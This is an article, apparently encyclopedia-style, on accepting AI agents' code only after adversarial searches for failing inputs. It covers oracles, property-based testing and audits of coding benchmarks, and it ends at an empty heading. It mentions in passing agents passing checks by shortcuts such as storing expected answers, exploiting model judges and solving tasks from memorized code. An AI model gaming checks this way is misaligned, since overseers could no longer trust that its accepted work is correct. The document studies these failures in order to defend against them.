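# Adversarial falsification as an acceptance criterion for autonomous agent work

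## What it means to accept an agent's work only after trying to refute it

Adversarial falsification is a rule that finished software is accepted only after a deliberate search for an input that makes it fail has found none. Programmers used such searches long before AI, but the searches matter more now because agents write much of the new code. Agents are language models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a shell and an editor. An agent usually hands in a patch (a set of changes to existing code), often as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the patch into a shared project. The acceptance check is the procedure for deciding whether the project takes the work or sends it back. It can be done by a person reading the code or a program running tests.

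Reviewers have trouble keeping up with agents' work by reading alone. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours. Creating a pull request with an agent takes far less effort than reviewing one, so the queue grows unless it is filtered by something that takes less effort than a maintainer's review.

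People usually accept an agent's work if it passes fixed tests, meaning inputs and expected results that someone wrote before judging the work and does not change in response to it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of incorrect code that passed such tests. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function found the right elements, but its last line converted them to a set, a data structure that does not keep order. The function still passed every fixed test because the answers, such as 2, 3, 4, happened to come out in order.

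An adversarial search starts from the submitted function instead. It is an automated or model-driven attempt to find an input on which the work is wrong, and it can try thousands of lists or target the suspicious last line. Giving the function the list 6, 8, 1 twice is enough to break the order. A concrete, reproducible input like this is a counterexample. New inputs also defeat the crudest kind of shortcut (a way of passing the check without doing the intended task), because a function that only stores the expected answers to the known tests has nothing to return for any other list.

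### From submission to verdict

The check runs as a loop.

1. The agent submits its work, and the check fixes that version so that every later result refers to the same code.
2. The search generates inputs and runs the work on each. An oracle, meaning whatever decides for a given input whether the observed behaviour is right or wrong, sorts the results. For the list function, the oracle could be a slower version that everyone trusts.
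3. When a failure turns up, the check runs the same input again to confirm it, then shrinks it, cutting the input down for as long as it still fails. A failure on two lists of forty numbers might shrink to two lists that hold only 1 and 8.
4. A person or a model judges the reduced failure. Did the work have to handle this input at all, and is the oracle right about the answer?
5. If the counterexample stands, the work goes back to the agent, and the revised version enters the loop from the top. If the search spends its budget without a valid counterexample, the check accepts the work.

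It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to tell whether a failed test reveals a real bug. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tests existing Python libraries. It reads the documentation and source code, proposes properties (rules that must hold for every valid input, such as "decoding an encoded value returns the value"), writes and runs tests for them, and reconsiders each failure before reporting a bug. Across 100 packages, it produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring fifth, examined a random 50 of the rest and judged 56% of them valid. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was only modestly better than chance.

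In one of the invalid reports, the agent tested whether a date library's Easter function always returns a Sunday and found years in which it does not. The failure was reproducible, but the maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, because those dates belonged to the Julian calendar. An acceptance check that rejected the function on this evidence would have made a false rejection, which means rejecting correct work. The opposite error is a false acceptance, in which incorrect work is accepted, as happened with the unsorted list function. Ranking the reports by a stricter rubric helps, since 18 of the 21 highest-scoring reports were valid.

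### Why one failure outweighs any number of passes

A claim that a function is correct covers every valid input, so one wrong answer on such an input refutes it, even after a thousand correct ones. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

The argument behind the remark concerns a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life. Its users still need every possible one to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing argument for the circuit's correctness has to draw on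 its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them does prove it correct. Most work that agents hand in has far too many possible inputs for this.

Dijkstra also argued that small error rates matter because they compound. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly *p<sup>N</sup>*. By the same formula, if a project merges 100 patches that each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

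### Origins

The main search techniques are decades old. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of those they tried on each version of the system. They did this after one of them noticed that noise on a telephone line was crashing programs. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave the same generated program to several C compilers and treated any disagreement between them as a candidate bug, so nobody had to work out the right answer for every test. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, let Haskell programmers write down properties and have a tool check them on random inputs. The tool's output reflects Dijkstra's asymmetry. It prints either "Falsifiable" with the counterexample or a message that the property passed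 100 tests, a number Claessen and Hughes called rather arbitrary.

EvalPlus, built by Liu and colleagues in 2023, applied these ideas to code written by language models. It was an early sign that the tests used to score such code were too weak. It targeted HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. For every problem, EvalPlus gave ChatGPT the benchmark's own solution and had it generate about 30 difficult inputs. It then altered those inputs according to their type, for instance by adding one to an integer or repeating a list item, and discarded results that broke the problem's stated conditions. Finally, it ran the model's code and a reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

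The average number of tests per problem rose to 764. GPT-4's share of solved problems fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones, so the weak tests had distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

This result depends less on the number of tests than on how they are chosen. Liu and colleagues also looked for much smaller sets of tests that would be nearly as effective. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on about 11 tests per problem chosen only to exercise the same branches of the reference code as the full set. Its score fell to 78.7%, close to the full-set result, with about 14 tests per problem chosen because they had exposed other models' wrong answers. This favours a search directed at likely errors, although EvalPlus does not direct its search at individual submissions, since it generates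 its tests once per problem, before any submission arrives.

In the same comparison, Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the benchmark's own solutions, or 11% of the problems. One solution, meant to validate dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. A check that used this solution as the reference would reject a correct submission.

### What maintainers made of patches that passed

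HumanEval problems are single functions, but agents work on whole projects. The best-known benchmark for project-level work is SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the resulting patch. A patch that passes the available tests is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an IBM agent's incorrect patch to a function called PolyFit, which the benchmark scored as correct because the test checked too little.

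Estimates of how often wrong patches pass their tests vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one analysis in which 12.75% of 251 patches from an early agent were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of plausible patches from three systems were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used tests built to expose such errors and put the share at about one in five.

Those studies test whether the code behaves correctly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether project maintainers would accept it. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with human-screened tests. The main analysis covered patches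 that had passed the automated grader. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Reviewers are inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the grader's, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the acceptance rate was only a third to a half of the rate at which patches passed the tests.

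To test whether the 68% baseline merely reflected fussy maintainers, METR counted a patch as a success whenever the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

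METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because maintainers normally require tests. But the agents had only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage to human contributors, who can revise a patch after review. METR explicitly does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents.

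The grader rarely rejected valid work. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found valid work for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that these fixed tests erred mostly by accepting wrong or unwanted work.

Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it failed in its core function (it didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs), it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. METR charts these reasons for each model instead of giving one overall percentage, and the split varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the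 tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Press accounts of the study emphasized different findings. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stressed the functional errors, while an engineer interviewed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) noted that maintainers rarely complained of damage to other code.

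For an acceptance check, the types of problems matter more than the total. If a patch leaves the bug in place or breaks another feature, some input or sequence of actions will show it, and a search may find it. But a search for failing inputs won't reveal that a function is needlessly long or that a patch perfectly meets the wrong requirement. Writing in December 2026, Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has.

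## Deciding what counts as a wrong result

A search can only find faults that its oracle can detect, so whoever builds an acceptance check has to choose the oracle first. The choice is hard because nobody knows the right answers in advance for most programs, and working them out by hand for thousands of generated inputs would take too long. Testers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from what a tester does and observes to true or false. It is partial because an oracle may give no verdict on some inputs. They also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict, but point out that nobody knows it except in the most trivial cases.

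In practice, an oracle can accept incorrect behaviour and reject correct behaviour. The literature uses "soundness" and "completeness" for the absence of these errors, but writers disagree about which term refers to which error. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, whereas *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour.

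Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model helped produce or apply an oracle. They recommend asking what a person could point to in order to defend any oracle's verdict. A person can point to a crash without knowing anything about the task. Other oracles require some knowledge of the task, and a human judge may need to understand all of it.

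### Kinds of oracle, from crashes to human judgement

The least demanding oracle counts a crash as a failure. It can also use reports from sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading past the end of an array. A segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a program for touching memory it may not use, is a fault in any program. An ordinary error message is weaker evidence, because raising an error can be the right response to bad input. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017) points out that test generators usually produce many tests that pass these oracles, and that passing doesn't show the behaviour is correct. The list function that returned its answer unsorted, for example, never crashes. Crash oracles are most useful for parsers and other code that handles untrusted data, but they take so little effort that almost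 any check can include one.

A property requires someone to state a rule. For the list function, the rule "each item is larger than the one before" exposes the unsorted answer. It doesn't specify which items belong in the answer, so a function that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would satisfy it. Properties work best where a rule is easier to state than the answer is to compute. The next section explains how to write them.

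Sometimes people don't know what the output for a given input should be, but they do know how changing the input should affect it. A metamorphic relation is a rule that describes this effect, and it is checked by comparing two runs of the same program. For example, a function that finds the common elements of two lists should return the same result when the lists are swapped. This rule catches a function that copies repeated items from its first list, because it returns [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 3], but [2] when the lists are swapped. The rule misses errors that affect both runs equally. A function that should sort its output but doesn't will pass if it returns the same wrong order both times.

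When an agent changes existing code, the old version provides an expected answer for every input it could handle. Comparing the two versions is good for finding features that a patch broke by accident. It can't reveal a bug that both versions share, and a difference between them isn't necessarily a fault, because most patches are meant to change something. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old version of Meta's code and failed on the new one. They asked engineers whether 41 of these differences were intended. The engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Dismissing an intended change took only a few minutes, so it was worth asking even though most of the alarms were false.

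A check can answer part of that question before it compares anything. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, built a tool called ORION that uses a pull request's description and code to list which behaviour should change and which should stay the same. In one of their examples, a patch to the video downloader yt-dlp was supposed to handle dead Vimeo links in Patreon posts, but its new validity check couldn't read the link format and treated working links as dead too. *Testora* (2025), an earlier tool that also uses the change's description, missed the bug because its tests covered only dead links. ORION's list of behaviour to preserve included downloading from working links, and a test of that behaviour failed on the patched version.

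Telling intended changes from accidental ones remains difficult. On 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression, ORION's best F1 score was 0.61, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every pull request. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of regressions found. ORION still found nine reproducible bug candidates among 1,459 recently merged pull requests, and maintainers confirmed eight of them.

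An independent reference is another program that does the same job. It can expose bugs in code that has no earlier version, and it suits work such as translating a program into another language or replacing a slow function with a fast one. It misses any mistake that both programs share, so it is more reliable when the two were developed separately. Mughal and Bilal trust an independently developed program most and the majority answer of several programs written by one model least. The reference can also be wrong. HumanEval's own solutions, for example, contained defects.

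A written specification doesn't depend on any program, so it can expose a mistake that every existing version makes. It was the main authority in 35 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, more than any other source. It is a good choice when the documentation is detailed enough to settle disputes, but it covers only what its writer thought to include. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays, *a* and *b*. It had two rules: the result contains no duplicates, and for every *x*,

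*x* ∈ result ⇒ *x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The implication must hold in both directions (⇔), so that every common element also has to appear in the result.

People can judge results against expectations that nobody wrote down, and they may notice that the request itself makes no sense. But they are slow and, as METR's baseline showed, inconsistent, so it makes sense to save their time for failures that the search has already confirmed and shrunk, and for questions that no program can settle.

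Many checks use a language model in place of the person. Mughal and Bilal warn that a model relying only on its own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) compares checks for training coding agents. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of what people want. Model judges capture more of it, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Expert review avoids both weaknesses but doesn't scale.

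### Why one oracle is not enough

An agent working towards a single measurable goal may meet it with something useless, as with the specification that an empty list satisfied. Mughal and Bilal found reports of oracles too loose to detect faults in 38 of their 83 studies, and of oracles too strict in 11. They caution that these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs.

*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) recommends pairing oracles that pull in opposite directions. Its main example is an analysis in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, that determines before a program runs which bits of a number are certain to be 0 or 1. For each operation, a transfer function uses what is known about the inputs' bits to work out which bits of the result are certain. For instance, if one of two factors is even, the last bit of their product must be 0.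 A transfer function is sound if it never claims certainty about a bit that could turn out otherwise, and precise if it identifies as many certain bits as possible.

Soundness and precision are each easy to achieve alone. An empty transfer function, which provides no information, is sound and fast but useless. If soundness doesn't matter, a function can be as precise as anyone likes by marking every bit as known. Regehr gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision. The resulting functions were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in the group's own earlier work with randomised search. The essay gives no figures for this comparison. Regehr had set no limit on code size, and some of the functions were rather large, but a limit would be easy to add.

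The same idea fixes the specification for common elements. Requiring every item in the result to be in both arrays rules out extra items, and requiring every item the arrays share to be in the result rules out missing ones. The two-way arrow combines these two opposed oracles into one rule.

Regehr calls each quality without an oracle a "degree of freedom" and expects agents to do badly on some of them. Speed is fairly easy to check, for example by counting the instructions a program executes. Regehr suspects that such a count would have improved the slow code generated by Claude's C compiler.

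Regehr knows of no good executable oracle for software architecture. An agent developed JustHTML, an HTML parser, against a large existing test suite, but the resulting design was hard to build on, and the project's author had to guide the agent through restructuring it. Needless complexity is also hard to detect automatically. When Regehr asked an agent for some LLVM instrumentation, it also added an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel threads, though LLVM is single-threaded. Security is partly testable. Fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs, find many vulnerabilities but may not detect misuse of a cryptography library.

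Regehr's list also includes the polish of a graphical interface, where the Qwen Team has made some progress. Its judge is an agent that operates a web page in a live browser and scores the page's function and appearance against a rubric. The score still depends on a model's judgement, so it is less definite than a soundness checker's verdict.

### When the oracle is stricter than the task

An oracle can also check for things the task never required. OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-issue benchmark from METR's study. The audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark).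 OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left open. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a diagram tool, to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug in a function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

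The maintainers in METR's study found almost no valid work among the patches that had failed. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because an agent's patch can be wrong even when the problem's tests are unfair. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether the patches that had failed were correct.

Tests that are too strict can favour a model that has already seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from about the right version of Django.

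OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

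Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict or prompts that omitted or misstated what the tests required. Others had tests that checked too little. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that a model passed.

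OpenAI says some tests are too strict because contributors write them to validate the particular change in a pull request, often after a long discussion with maintainers, and not to define what every valid solution must do. An acceptance check that reuses such tests can reject valid solutions for the same reason.

Removing every strict test would go too far, because reviewers enforce requirements that functional tests leave out. A contributor to Pydantic, a data validation library, wanted to omit certain extra fields from its output. The first version omitted them but changed a public format, and a reviewer objected that the change would break other people's code. The contributor switched to a compatible design, though a test of the output alone would have accepted either version.

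*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review comments like this one into 303 repair tasks across 75 Python projects. Each task has an inserted bug, a test for the repair and a test for the reviewer's constraint. *SWE-Gate* includes a task only if it has one patch that passes both tests and another plausible patch that fixes the bug but breaks the constraint. The constraint can therefore be met, but fixing the bug does not guarantee that it is.

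Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34.3%) broke a review constraint the agents had been given in writing. The rate for the best model, GPT-5.5, was 29.5%. Ordinary patches may break review constraints less often, because He and colleagues chose tasks where a natural repair would break one. The three stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that reached beyond the reported failure, such as handling related cases or releasing resources properly.

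Stating the constraint helped. GPT-5.5 passed both tests on 52.8% of tasks when it knew the constraint and on 41.3% when it didn't. The other models gained between 1.0 and 4.9 percentage points. All four fixed somewhat fewer bugs when they knew the constraint, although He and colleagues ran each model only once per task in each condition.

When the agents did not know about the constraint, the test for it resembled the unfair tests in OpenAI's audits. The same test can be reasonable for one agent and too strict for another, depending on whether the agent could have learned of the requirement from the request or the project.

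### From a vague request to checkable requirements

Missing information can account for a large share of failures. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. The model passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of tasks when it had only the client's incomplete request and the supplied files, on 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and on 75% when it had the full requirements from the start.

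Even a short request can be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appears twice. Only the person who made the request can say which is right. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user about them. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

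These findings suggest a procedure for preparing an acceptance check:

1. List the behaviour that should change and the behaviour that must stay the same. Add any constraints that reviewers have enforced on similar work, and give the agent the whole list.
2. Ask models for several solutions and run them on the same inputs. Where the outputs differ, show the requester the input and the competing answers, then turn the decision into a test. Agreement between the solutions doesn't prove that the request is clear, since they may all rest on the same wrong reading.
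3. If the requester can't answer, look for a precedent in the documentation or the existing code. If two readings remain reasonable, either choose one and tell the agent before it starts, or make the oracle accept both. If the requester doesn't care what happens on an input, leave it out of the search.
4. For each requirement, choose the oracle that assumes the least but would still notice a violation. Then think of the laziest submission that would pass, such as an empty list, and add an opposed requirement that rules it out.
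5. Separate hard requirements from soft ones and decide how to handle conflicts. Regehr treats a failing test as a reason to stop but would tolerate a program that is a little slow, and suggests giving the agent a formula for trade-offs such as speed against code size.
6. Test the oracle on correct solutions written in different ways and on mutants, which are deliberately wrong versions made to see whether a check notices them. Li and colleagues did this for all 100 tasks, and their tests accepted both correct versions and rejected the mutant each time. Each mutant broke only one of about five requirements, however, so a more thorough trial would include a mutant for every requirement.
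7. Assign whatever still has no oracle, such as the architecture, to a named human reviewer.

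## Property-based testing: checking general rules on generated inputs

In property-based testing, a person or a model states a property, and a program generates inputs in search of one that breaks it. Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a bill of *t* cents among *k* people by charging each person `t//k`, which is *t* divided by *k* with any remainder dropped. The function passes the project's two fixed tests, which split 100 cents among four people and 90 cents among three, because both amounts divide evenly. But if three people split 100 cents, they pay 33 cents each and one cent goes unpaid.

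One property that exposes the fault is "the shares sum to *t* and differ by at most one cent". The tester doesn't need to work out the correct shares for each bill, so the test can run on as many bills as time allows.

### How a property test runs

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an attempt to check, by sampling, the statement

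∀*x* ∈ *X*: pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *X* is the set of all possible inputs, pre(*x*) is true when *x* is valid, *f* is the function and *P* is the property. The test runs in four steps.

1. A generator draws an input. For the bill, it could draw an amount in whole cents and a number of people from 1 to 10. It should never draw zero people, because the function doesn't have to handle that.
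2. The test runs the function and evaluates the property on the result. If the property holds, the generator draws again. Hypothesis, the main property-testing library for Python, stops after 100 inputs by default.
3. If the property fails, the library shrinks the input. Starting from (100, 3), it might discard (0, 3), which passes, and keep (50, 3), which fails because the shares sum to 48. The process ends at (1, 2), where two people owe one cent and neither pays it. Nothing simpler fails, because the function is always right for an empty bill or a single payer.
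4. Hypothesis saves the failing input and tries it first on the next run. The acceptance check can also add it to the fixed tests, in case a later revision brings the fault back.

The function is wrong whenever *k* doesn't divide *t*. If the amounts are spread evenly, *k* divides *t* with probability 1/*k*, so the share of random inputs that expose the fault is

1 − (1/10)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 0.71.

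Ten independent draws would all miss it about five times in a million. A rarer fault is much harder to find. If the function failed only on a bill of exactly 5,000 cents, and the generator drew evenly from 0 to 9,999, one draw in 10,000 would reveal it on average.

The choice of property matters as much as the number of draws. Checking that there are *k* shares never exposes the missing cent, because the function always returns *k* shares. The rule is still useful, because without it a function could pass the other two rules by charging the whole bill to one person and returning a single share. Together, the three rules determine the shares except for their order. If *r* people pay *a* + 1 cents and the rest pay *a*, with *r* less than *k*, then *ka* + *r* = *t*. So *a* must be the quotient and *r* the remainder from dividing *t* by *k*, which gives 34, 33 and 33 for the bill of 100 cents.

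### Families of property

Most useful properties belong to a few families. Each family has a typical wrong program that satisfies it.

| Family | Example | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A sorted list has the same items as the original | One that returns the list unsorted |
| Round trip | Decoding an encoded value returns the value | An encoder and decoder that both return their input unchanged |
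| Inverse operations | Adding an item to a basket and removing it leaves the basket as it was | Two operations that do nothing |
| Idempotence | Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once | A delete operation that does nothing |
| Agreement with a simpler version | A fast search finds the same item as a scan of the whole list | One that shares a mistake with the simple version |
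| Metamorphic | sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) | One that returns 0 for every *x* |
| State machine | After any sequence of commands, at most one direction at a junction has a green light | One that keeps every light red |

The first property to test usually follows from the task. Code that writes a format and reads it back should have a round-trip property. If there is a slow but obvious way to compute the answer, checking that the code agrees with it is usually the strongest choice, because this checks the whole output. Code that keeps data between calls needs a state machine test, which generates sequences of operations, because some faults appear only after certain operations in a certain order. Invariants and metamorphic rules suit tasks where the answer is hard to compute another way. The last column of the table can help identify the next property to add. For instance, a round-trip test for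 a compression tool needs a second rule that repetitive files get smaller.

People tend to rely on a few of these families. *Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) reports an observational study at the trading firm Jane Street, where developers mostly used comparisons between programs, invariants, round trips and simple rules that two ways of computing a result should agree. Agents also favor some families over others. Naziri and colleagues classified a sample of 500 tests that an agent had written for ten programs. They estimate that 54% of all the agent's tests mainly checked a condition on a single outcome, 41% compared the outcome with another run or implementation, and only 3.5% checked a round trip.

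### Taking properties from the requirements

An agent can derive properties from the code it is testing or from the request the code should fulfil. Code is a risky source for an acceptance check. If the bill-splitting function had the comment "everyone pays the rounded-down share", the function would pass a property based on that comment despite the missing cent.

Kiro, an Amazon Web Services coding environment whose agent writes a specification before it writes code, derives properties from requirements. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* explains the process with a traffic-light simulator. One requirement is that two directions are never green at the same time. Kiro rewrites it as a property that begins "for any sequence of operations", then writes a Hypothesis test and a generator of operations such as changing a signal or switching on emergency mode. The developer can go directly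 from the requirement to its test. When a test fails, Kiro can use the shrunk counterexample to repair the code. If the specification may be wrong instead of the code, Kiro prompts the developer to choose whether to change the code, the specification or the test.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether properties come from the requirements or only from the code. The study used 25 applications that agents had built from product requirements documents, and Claude Opus 5 tested each one in two ways. In the first, it saw only the code. In the second, it had to write properties from the requirements before opening the code. It could then use the code to find inputs likely to break those properties and to add more properties.

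The tester that began with the requirements wrote 566 tests and found 126 candidate bugs, while the code-only tester wrote 1,384 tests and found 113. Only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs turned up in both searches. Of the bugs that only the requirements-first tester found, 61% were errors of logic or state, such as wrong calculations and stale data. Almost half of those that only the code-only tester found were errors in input handling, such as letting an oversized value reach the database. An acceptance check therefore has reason to draw tests from both the requirements and the code, and to judge correctness by the requirements. The bug counts rest largely on the judgement of another Claude Opus 5 agent, which reviewed the failing tests without knowing which tester had written them.

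A tester without a specification may also invent requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested model-written solutions to short Python tasks, such as splitting money. A tester that planned its cases without the specification caught 2 of 30 bugs. It caught 27 with the specification as a plain paragraph, and all 30 with a list of rules and one test per rule. A property-based tester without the specification caught 28, but it also invented requirements, which would cause false rejections in an acceptance check.

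If a model writes a specification, a person needs to review it, even if the specification is good. Pierce welcomes tools such as Kiro that help people turn informal requirements into properties, but warns against letting AI write specifications alone. Properties make the review easier because a person can read "at most one direction is green" much faster than the code that controls the traffic lights.

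### What properties add to fixed tests

Property-based testing finds faults in some programs that have already passed fixed tests. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, introduces X-PBT, a method in which models write properties for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP+, two benchmarks of short Python problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the solutions. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed the private, held-out tests failed one.

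A failure could mean that the property is wrong, so Holloway and colleagues checked the results in two ways. They rotated the models that wrote the properties and found that the failure rates did not come from models favouring or penalising their own code, though rotation can't rule out a misreading that all the models share. They also audited failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A check that dismissed every property the reference solution violates would have missed these bugs.

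Fixed tests remain useful alongside properties. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 HumanEval problems whose standard solutions were known to fail on extended tests. Each kind detected the bug in 11 problems, and together they detected it in 13. The sample is tiny, but it makes sense that the two kinds would catch different bugs, because a fixed test can check one exact answer even when nobody has thought of a general rule for it.

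The counterexamples can also help an agent repair its work. In *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, He, Shao and colleagues (2025) built Property-Generated Solver, in which a Generator writes the program and a Tester writes properties. They explain the split using prime factorisation. Asked for the prime factors of 12, a model might forget the repetition and return 2 and 3 instead of 2, 2 and 3. If the same model writes a test, it may make the same mistake and expect 2 and 3. The property "the factors multiply to the original number" exposes the error, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 12.

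The Tester writes up to five properties per problem and screens them before use. A property must accept the known correct answers in the public tests, and it should reject wrong outputs from earlier versions of the program. The Tester then generates 20 inputs. If the program breaks a property, the Generator receives the input, the wrong output and the broken property, and tries again. This repeats for up to five rounds.

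Property-Generated Solver raised the share of problems solved by an average of 9.2 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks, compared with asking the model once. Much of the gain comes from allowing any revision at all, since its lead over the best competing repair method in each comparison was between 1.3 and 6.8 points. The properties also contributed information that the public tests lacked. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, He and colleagues looked at programs that started out wrong but that the model could fix with feedback from every hidden test. With feedback from public tests alone, the model fixed 46.6% of them, and adding properties raised this to 75.9%.

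Small counterexamples made the best feedback. The strongest model solved 74.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems when the Tester reported the shortest failing input, and 71.5% when it reported the longest. On hard problems, the weakest model solved only 1.1% at the first attempt but wrote accurate checks for 48.9%. Checking was far easier than solving, but the checks still need screening because about half of them were wrong.

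### Agents that look for properties in existing software

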